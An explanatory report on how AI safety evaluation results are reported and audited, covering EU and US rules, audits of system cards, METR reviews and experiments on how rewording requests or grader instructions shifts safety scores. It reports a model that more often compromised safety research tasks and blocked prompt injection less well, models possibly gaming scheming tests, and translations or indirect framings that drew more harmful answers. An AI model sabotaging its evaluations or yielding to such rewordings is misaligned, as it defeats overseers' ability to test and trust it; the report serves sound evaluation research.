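How evaluators should report withheld material depends on why they withhold it. For a hazardous dataset, they should describe how they built and validated it, and perhaps add invented examples. They can send jailbreak methods securely to the developer or a government institute and give the public a general description. To limit contamination, they should keep some items private and compare scores on the private and public items. ISED thinks this would substantially reduce the risk only if evaluators withheld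 a large share of the items, because developers can use published items to generate similar training data. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

Commercial confidentiality is absent from ISED's reasons for withholding detail. STREAM, the EU code and the state laws all make some allowance for it.

ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more often and points them to one from the American centre. It also warns that rigid formats could encourage gaming or limit innovation, so it wants templates to stay flexible.

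### The European model report

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. From August 2026, the Commission can fine companies that violate the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

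The Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The company may finish the report up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim version and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. The report must contain all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with:

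- the tasks, the scoring method and the elicitation
- how scores compare across model versions and test settings, and with human scores where these apply
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion

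The duty to supply all relevant results leaves less room for selective reporting than any of the voluntary texts, although the company still makes the first judgement about relevance. The random samples also help, since the company can't choose only flattering examples. However, in the invented refusal test, where 5.4% of answers were unsafe, five random samples would include an unsafe answer only about 24% of the time. The Office can ask for more samples, but it would need more than 50 to have a 95% chance of seeing an unsafe answer.

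Appendix 3 of the chapter requires the evaluations themselves to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Internal validity means the result is true of the test and not caused by a fault in the method. External validity means the result also holds in the conditions the test is supposed to represent. Reproducibility means someone who repeats the test gets a consistent result. If the share of unsafe answers triples when users change their phrasing, a developer who tested only one wording could hardly claim external validity.

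The appendix also requires testers to try about as hard to bring out dangerous capabilities as a realistic attacker would. Companies must generally involve independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. STREAM does not set such a standard for the tests.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories must publish a summary of the model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards only at a high level, so it need not include a table of scores.

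### California and New York

California, by contrast, makes publication the main duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a material risk that a model will contribute, through certain dangerous uses or behaviours, to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage.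 Large developers must separately publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage such risks.

The law specifies the topics to cover but not the format, so a developer can put the information in an ordinary system card. It does not require sample sizes, confidence intervals, prompts or separate results for each prompt wording. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

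This ban on misleading statements might cover extreme selective reporting. It would be harder to apply to an accurate figure from a favourable test setting, particularly since the law requires only a summary.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law closely follows California's, which has no such requirement. As in California, developers will publish their frameworks and transparency reports in a format of their choosing. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

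### The same result under different rules

The table gives the main readers of a report under each text, and how much of it the public sees.

| Text | Force | Main readers | Public access | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Technical staff and users of evaluation reports | Evaluator decides | Free |
| International Network guide | Voluntary | Clients of third-party evaluators, including businesses and governments | Evaluator decides | Free |
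| ISED post | Voluntary | Public, trusted bodies and developers, at different levels of detail | Yes by default, except for sensitive details | Flexible template |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary to sign, backed by the AI Act | EU AI Office | Summary, where necessary | Required topics, free layout |
| California SB 53 | Law | Public and state officials | Yes, with redactions | Required topics, free layout |
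| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Public and state officials | Yes, with redactions | Required topics, free layout |

If the 200 requests in the refusal test all concerned biological weapons, the result would be relevant to a systemic or catastrophic risk. A developer that had signed the EU code would then have to give the AI Office the rates for all five wordings, which ranged from 3% to 9%, if they helped to explain the risk. In California, it could publicly state in one sentence that the model refused the great majority of dangerous requests. If the requests were instead for threatening letters to former partners, as in the example item, California's duty to summarise results would probably not apply.

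## What audits of published reports have found

Most of these rules let developers decide how much detail to publish, and several groups have checked what developers included. Some compared published reports with a checklist, some analysed large collections of test results, and METR reviewed reports with access to part of a company's internal evidence. All of this work is observational, so it can show what developers disclosed at a particular time but not whether a template or a law would have made them disclose more.

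### Three reports scored against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published all three before STREAM appeared, so the scores show what they disclosed without the standard rather than how well they complied with it.

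The authors used STREAM's scoring rules to mark every applicable criterion for each chemical or biological benchmark as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For most benchmarks, two authors worked independently and recorded their reasons. All three then met to resolve disagreements, and decided by majority vote in the few cases where they could not agree. Only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. The authors also sent their draft assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores.

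No benchmark came close to meeting all the criteria that applied to it. In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

The developers did better as a group. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one benchmark in one of the reports earned partial or full credit, including eight criteria for which at least one earned full credit. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies could improve quickly by copying each other. For example, all three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals.

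Nobody met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of them: an example question from the test, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. The lack of examples matters most for private tests. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers can't tell from its description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

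Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect for the virology test, because the experts took a harder version than the model did.

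OpenAI's result on the virology test is a more striking example. OpenAI used a version with only one correct answer per question, on which o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio later ran that version on both models, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have missed this gain in a dangerous skill.

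The easier version made o3 look like less of an advance than it was, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI chose it for that reason. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report. However, OpenAI did not explain how the choice might affect the result, as it did for another benchmark in the same report.

Some of the gaps that all three reports share also have reasonable explanations. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld example questions and elicitation details because of security, contamination or commercial secrecy, and they recommend the remedies that STREAM already allows. On the third gap, OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for many individual tests, but neither explains publicly how a different combination of results would have changed its verdict.

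Three reports are a small sample, and the auditors deliberately chose companies that were relatively open. Other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little for a useful comparison, so typical practice in spring 2025 was probably worse than these scores suggest. However, the auditors' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. All three auditors had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with their scores or criteria.

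### Missing and late reports

Auditors cannot apply a checklist until a report is published. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until April, saying it considered the March release experimental. Reed and colleagues scored the 27 June version of the card. Unless the auditor also records the publication date, a report can therefore get the same score whether it appears on the day of release or three months later.

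The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared what a wider group of eight developers had disclosed about their tests in four areas of risk. The table simplifies its findings. A dash means the institute found no mention of an evaluation.

| Developer and model | Chemical and biological | Cybersecurity | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
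|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes, without details | Yes | – | – |
| DeepSeek, R1 | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | – | – | – | – |

Of the 32 combinations of developer and risk, 15 have no entry. The three Chinese developers have no results in any area, although Z.ai stated that it ran its final safety tests on the version it released. The models all date from 2025 and have since been replaced, so the table reflects that year's reports, not current ones.

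Reports that receive the same "yes" in an audit can disclose very different amounts of information. Anthropic's account of its misalignment tests is 65 pages long, while xAI's covers parts of two pages. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for chemical and biological risks but did not disclose their scope or methods.

Auditors can also disagree about the same model's documentation. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with giving human and expert baselines for its tests of chemical, biological and similar risks, but Reed and colleagues say these were missing from the Gemini report they scored. The two groups may have read different versions or disagreed about what counts as a baseline. An audit is easier to check when the auditors publish the passage they based each judgement on.

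### Missing settings in 100,000 results

*Evaluation Cards* is a much larger audit, covering 101,955 results from 30 organisations on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It used software to check which details accompanied each score. Most of the results concern general capabilities, and English-language tests and the largest models are over-represented, so the audit is better evidence about how AI tests are reported in general than about safety reports.

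The team sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a specific metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) were missing at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the only required settings are the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Temperature was missing for 93.9% of combinations and maximum length for 95.6%.

For agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a task in many steps, the list also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. No agentic result in the collection was reported with a plan or limits. The limits matter because a model allowed 500 steps can do much more than one allowed only 20.

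Even the remaining 3.5% may be hard to reproduce. The list leaves out hardware and the random seed, a number that lets a tester repeat the same random choices. The two basic settings also don't show how the testers worded their prompts. In the invented refusal test, a developer could pass this check by disclosing both settings, even if it published only the result for wording A.

The team also compared developers' and outside testers' entries for 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. Developers' entries contained an average of 0.0% of the basic settings, while outside testers' entries contained 16.6%. This comparison is fairer than one across the whole collection because both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks.

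The figure covers only settings that reached the collection, and the software may have missed some that developers described in the text of a system card. Outside testers also have an advantage if they use common harnesses, which save settings automatically in a form that the team's software can read. The gap is still a problem for readers who want to compare scores, since they would have to search through hundreds of pages for details that could have been reported with each score.

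Background information about the benchmarks was also limited. The team looked for 28 items about each one, such as its purpose and known limitations, and the median score was 10.7%, equivalent to three items. However, much of this information comes from automatically generated descriptions, which the team could match to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark may well have had no match, so some of the missing information could exist in the original papers.

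### Why two figures for disagreement differ so much

Readers can rarely make up for poor documentation by checking whether several organisations got similar scores for the same model. Of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark in the collection, 98.2% have results from only one party.

Only 0.8% of safety benchmark results come solely from the model's own developer, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. When a safety result has a single reporter, that reporter is therefore often an outside tester, but the collection contains no check of that tester's number either.

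The *Evaluation Cards* team gives two figures for how often reporters disagree by more than its 5% threshold. One is 7.2% and the other is 51.9%. They differ because the team was counting different things:

- The 7.2% is a share of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, which comes to about 65 pairs.
- The 51.9% is a share of 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric. The scores diverged in 94 of those groups.

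Many of the 900 pairs probably have no scores that can be compared directly. If a developer reports a model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and an outside tester reports only its accuracy on the algebra questions, the pair has no shared metric. It would still be included in the total used to calculate the 7.2%, even though it could never be counted as a disagreement. The second count can also include more disagreements because one pair may have several metrics.

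The 51.9% figure is more useful to someone who has two scores for the same metric and wants to know how often such scores conflict. It does not mean that half of all published scores are wrong, because it is based on only 181 groups, and organisations that retest a model may choose cases that already look doubtful.

Some of the divergence is probably also due to chance, since the team used the same threshold for every benchmark regardless of how many questions it had. If two testers each drew their own 100 questions for a model that would get 80% right in the long run, their scores would differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, even if both did everything correctly. With 1,000 questions each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

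### A system card with reassuring headlines

Auditors who read one document closely can notice problems of emphasis that they would miss by counting missing fields. In July 2026, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published a study of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the centre's researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models.

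Their main finding was that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some of the tests rely on Anthropic's internal software or proprietary methods. Others need a very large computing budget or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. The researchers saw similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors', but criticised it for no longer disclosing certain details about contaminated training data.

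Other testers had trouble even with the public model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests that testers sent to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The switch appeared in a separate log entry but not in the answer. Through the programming interface, the same kind of request led to a refusal, and testers could either count it as a failure or send the request to Opus 4.8. Two careful testers could therefore publish different scores for Fable 5 because they handled refusals differently. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5 unless Anthropic gave them access.

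Simula's most serious criticism was of how Anthropic reported safety results that had got worse. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test and evaluate it. The model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, and the model handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but the researchers thought it had given these results little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

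This criticism is partly a matter of judgement. Simula's summary gives only the ratio, and a sevenfold increase could be a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Readers would need both rates and the number of attempts to decide whether the headline was too reassuring. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and called the pattern an industry-wide problem.

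The complaint does identify a weakness in simple checklists. Anthropic would get full credit on such a checklist for disclosing a decline on page 200, even if its summary left most readers with the opposite impression. An auditor has to compare the summary with the tables to notice the mismatch.

### A survey of 16 employees

Companies also publish risk reports, in which they use test results and other evidence to argue that a model is acceptably safe. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR had access to some unpublished evidence when it examined this argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

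Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer learn much from them and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

METR identified several weaknesses in the survey:

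- The lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. Somebody who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as somebody who put it at 1%.
- Its introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule the capability in or out, and a heading referred to skills "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Both could have encouraged low estimates.
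- Five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers but did not do the same with those who had given the reassuring one.
- METR doubted that people can judge accurately how AI affects their own work, based on its earlier experiments with programmers.

Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had on reflection become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", reasoning that this person had clearly been answering something else.

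METR suggested a more accurate summary, which was that 15 participants put the probability below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. The correction changes the total only slightly, but outsiders could not have made it from the published report, because only information that Anthropic had shared privately showed that an answer was missing.

METR also thought the argument itself was incomplete. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but a model that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress dramatically. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five main claims it assessed.

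METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the report had been its only evidence. A report's conclusion can be right even when its published evidence doesn't establish it, which is a reason to judge the two separately.

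METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. In May, METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that took the correction into account. It recommended that future surveys use neutral wording, include more people and offer an answer such as "below 1%".

METR was not wholly independent of Anthropic, because the two had a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's blunt criticism is some evidence that it did not have to soften its conclusions to get them published.

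### More access, but less to read

METR looked at the same subject again after Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report, this time with much more access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

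Readers cannot check most of the reasons for these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic allowed METR to share its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

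Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would add to the risks that worried METR. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

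Both of his reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material falls under each. In May, METR had seen less but explained its reasoning more fully, so outsiders have to trust its judgement more for the November reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had less access for their October review, expected later reviews to have different terms.

### What a missing result can mean

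An auditor can see that information is missing from a published report, but usually not why. The developer may never have run the test, may have published the result elsewhere, or may have withheld it because it was dangerous, commercially sensitive or embarrassing. Google left two tasks out of a benchmark of AI research skills because they required internet access, which it considered a security risk. It also described the methods for its tests of scheming in a separate paper, not in the Gemini model card. An auditor using a checklist on the card alone would record both as gaps, although neither suggests that Google was hiding a bad score.

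In the invented refusal test, a developer that tried only wording A would publish the same report as one that tried all five wordings and reported only A. An auditor would need the test logs, or a plan the developer had filed before testing, to tell the two apart.

Outsiders occasionally find evidence of tests that a company never reported. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Its rules allowed companies to test variants privately and publish only the scores they wanted. LMArena, which runs the site, denied that this was unfair to companies that submitted fewer variants. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta.

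Choosing the best of many scores can produce an apparent improvement by chance alone. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the highest would on average be about two standard errors above the true level. In practice the variants differed, and a company has good reason to release the one that people like best. It can avoid an inflated score by testing the chosen model again on new votes and publishing that result. The ranking measures popularity, not safety, but the same bias would arise if a developer tested 27 versions of a model for harmful answers and reported only the lowest rate.

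Even a complete set of results might not settle whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of such behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether a model with a good score is safer or just learned in training to do well on the tests.

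## Experiments on how much rewording changes a score

Auditors can't tell from a published report whether a developer tried other wordings, but researchers can measure how much the choice of wording would have mattered. They give a model several versions of the same items that differ only in wording, then compare the scores. Because they control what changes, they can draw firmer conclusions about cause than the auditors could.

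The versions can differ in four ways:

- Paraphrase puts a request into different words.
- A format change alters the layout, the order of the answer options, or whether the model picks an answer or writes its own.
- Noise means typing errors, abbreviations and missing capitals.
- An environment change affects the tools and data that an agent uses in a multi-step task.

Even in an experiment, a gap between two scores doesn't prove that wording caused it. Rewording may have slightly changed the task, the grader may mark answers inconsistently, or the model's answers may vary between identical runs.

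### Prompt formatting

In the best-known early experiment on layout, Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed features such as the separators between parts of a prompt without changing its meaning (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). They used few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples before the real question. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model Meta released in 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. Layout still affected accuracy with larger models, more examples or training to follow instructions.

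The 76 points is the largest gap they found, not a typical one. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, a less famous finding but one more relevant to safety reports. A developer that tests two models with the same prompt may therefore favour one by accident.

Newer models seem much less sensitive to format. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, changed features such as date formats and the names of data fields in tasks for agents. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's scores, 13 of the 15 agents kept at least 90% of their original accuracy. The tasks were very different from those in the 2023 study, so the results are not directly comparable.

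Changing the answer format can have a larger effect because it may also change the task. In the virology test from the audits, o3's lead over o1 appeared only in the harder version. It is safer to treat two such versions as different tests than as two wordings of the same test.

### Harmful requests in five versions

For safety tests, the most detailed evidence comes from Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, on physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent crime. They sent each request to five models in the original English and in four other versions:

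- a paraphrase, which they made by machine-translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese, and back
- a Chinese translation
- a mixed version, with an English sentence structure and some phrases in Chinese
- an indirect version, which turned the request into a hypothetical or roundabout question

The team prepared the text in advance so that all five models received identical prompts. It used machine translation for the first three versions because a language model may refuse to reword a harmful request or may tone it down. It did not tune any version to defeat a model's safeguards.

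The table shows the percentage of requests that drew usable harmful help. The average covers all five versions, including the original. The last column counts a request if at least one of its versions drew harmful help.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Lowest and highest version | Average | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.3–13.5 | 8.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 4.3–7.0 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
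| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 10.8–15.1 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 6.5–14.9 | 10.2 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 6.8–20.0 | 15.7 | 25.1 |

Paraphrasing changed the overall rates by less than two points for four of the models and lowered DeepSeek-V3's by about five. No version was the most dangerous for every model. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The only increase among those six was for GPT-4o mini, whose rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5% with Chinese translation. The team could have missed smaller effects, because few requests changed from safe to unsafe or back.

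Although these averages are stable, the results for many individual requests changed with the wording. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that was about 48 of the 370 requests.

Whether a test with one wording gives too optimistic a picture, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, depends on the question. For three of the five models, the original wording gave a higher unsafe rate than the average of all five versions. But it understated the number of requests that could draw harmful help in at least one version. That number cannot be lower than the result for a single version, and it cannot fall as researchers add more, so only the size of the gap is informative.

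The choice of measure also affects how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro is third safest of the five by the average, but worst when a single unsafe version counts against it. A report that uses the stricter count has to state how many wordings the developer tried so that readers can compare the count with other results.

The researchers also calculated how many failures a smaller test would have found. On average, one randomly chosen version caught 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five versions, and three caught 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of versions, since a sixth could reveal new failures and lower both.

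Rewording also affects refusals of harmless requests. Of 250 harmless prompts that look risky, between 6% and 18% got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in another version. The harmless prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones, so the results don't show which problem is larger. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that benchmarks for excessive refusal mainly test each prompt separately. These benchmarks can measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, but not whether a small change of wording would reverse its decision.

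The five models are now old, and their successors may be either more stable or less. Still, the results suggest that the invented refusal test is realistic. DeepSeek-V3's developer could truthfully have reported an unsafe rate of 6.8% or 20.0%, about a threefold difference, like the one between 3% and 9% in the invented test. However, the 6.8% comes from the indirect version, which did not always ask for the same thing.

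### Checking that the meaning stays the same

Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare every new version with the original request. It classified about 92% of the paraphrases and 94% of the translated and mixed versions as keeping the harmful intent, but only 82% of the indirect versions. Some of these had softened a request for help into an abstract question. Milder requests may therefore partly explain DeepSeek-V3's low rate on the indirect versions, and a developer that published only the 6.8% would make the model look safer than it was.

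The team then excluded the versions that had changed the intent and counted again. The share of requests that failed in at least one version fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed the same for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, so altered meaning explains little of the main result. However, the same Claude model judged both whether a request had kept its meaning and whether the answer was harmful. People who had not seen the answers would provide a more independent check.

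Rabanser and colleagues describe fewer safeguards against this problem. They told GPT-4o to preserve all the information when it reworded their tasks, and they discarded any version shorter than ten characters. They don't mention a separate check on meaning. In one of their examples, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one reworded version is to find the population of Paris. The reworded version is easier because the agent no longer has to work out which city the user means.

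Other rewordings may lose a detail and make a task harder or impossible. If the same test also includes rewordings that make tasks easier, the effects can cancel out in the average and make the agent look more stable than it is. Researchers can make this easier to detect by publishing each original task beside its reworded versions.

### When the grader is the unstable part

A researcher can test the grader alone by keeping the answers fixed and rewording the grader's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) uses this method on six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer under 12 sets of instructions, which all used the same definition of harm. Each set told the grader either to assess the answer claim by claim or to judge it as a whole, and either described the grader as an expert or didn't.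 Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the grading instructions, although the answers were the same each time. Among instructions that differed only in phrasing, the rate still varied by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. DeepSeek V3 ranked last under every set of instructions, but models with similar scores, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed places in the ranking.

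Most of the instability came from copyright requests, whose rate moved by 39.6 points, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests and could account for about ten of those 12 points. The grader's wording mattered much less for chemical and biological requests (4.3 points) and cybercrime (3.5 points). Even so, four points is more than most of the paraphrase effects in the table above.

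Zhang had no human marks to compare with, so the experiment can't show which grading instructions were best. It does show why a developer should use the same grader and instructions for every wording and publish both. If the developer changed the instructions between wordings A and E in the invented refusal test, that change alone could produce the difference in scores.

Zhou and colleagues used one set of instructions throughout. They had one person grade 185 answers without seeing Claude's marks, then compared the two sets of marks. Agreement on harmful help, corrected for chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.92 for English and a little over 0.8 for Chinese and mixed text. Because only one person graded the answers, the check can't show whether people would agree with each other.

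GPT-4o also graded 250 of the answers. It marked 19 as harmful, close to Claude's 21, but the published agreement rate of 95.2% implies that only 14 answers were on both lists. Such errors can largely cancel out in an average. They matter more when researchers count requests that failed in any version, because wrongly marking one of the five answers as harmful is enough to record a failure.

### Subtracting the variation between identical runs

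A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so results may differ between wordings even when the wording has no effect. Researchers can estimate this variation by sending the original prompt several times. They should attribute a difference to wording only if it is larger than the differences between those repeated runs.

Zhou and colleagues sent each original request five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 at a temperature of zero, the least random setting. Almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording, but the grader's verdict on harmful help never changed for any of the 370 requests. When the requests were reworded, 9.2% became unsafe for GPT-4o mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Random variation at that setting therefore explains almost none of the effect in these two models.

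The team did not repeat the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect. It also did not test higher temperatures, so a developer that runs its refusal test at one would need its own repeated runs and could not rely on the result of zero.

The developer in the invented refusal test ran each wording only once and got 6 unsafe answers with wording A and 18 with wording E. It could run wording A another five times. If those runs gave between 4 and 8 unsafe answers, wording E would clearly stand out. If they gave between 5 and 17, most of the gap could be chance.

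Repeated runs also show whether an agent's failures are consistent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts two kinds of agent with the same average accuracy, one that always fails at the same tasks and one that fails at different tasks each time. The first is easier to manage because its developer can find the weak spots and restrict or repair them.

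### Agents, typing errors and changed tools

An agent's behavior can vary more than a single refusal, because a small difference at an early step can lead to a completely different search or action later. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

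They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, an agent helps a simulated airline customer with requests such as changing a flight. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. All the tasks were legitimate requests, so the results concern reliable performance rather than refusals.

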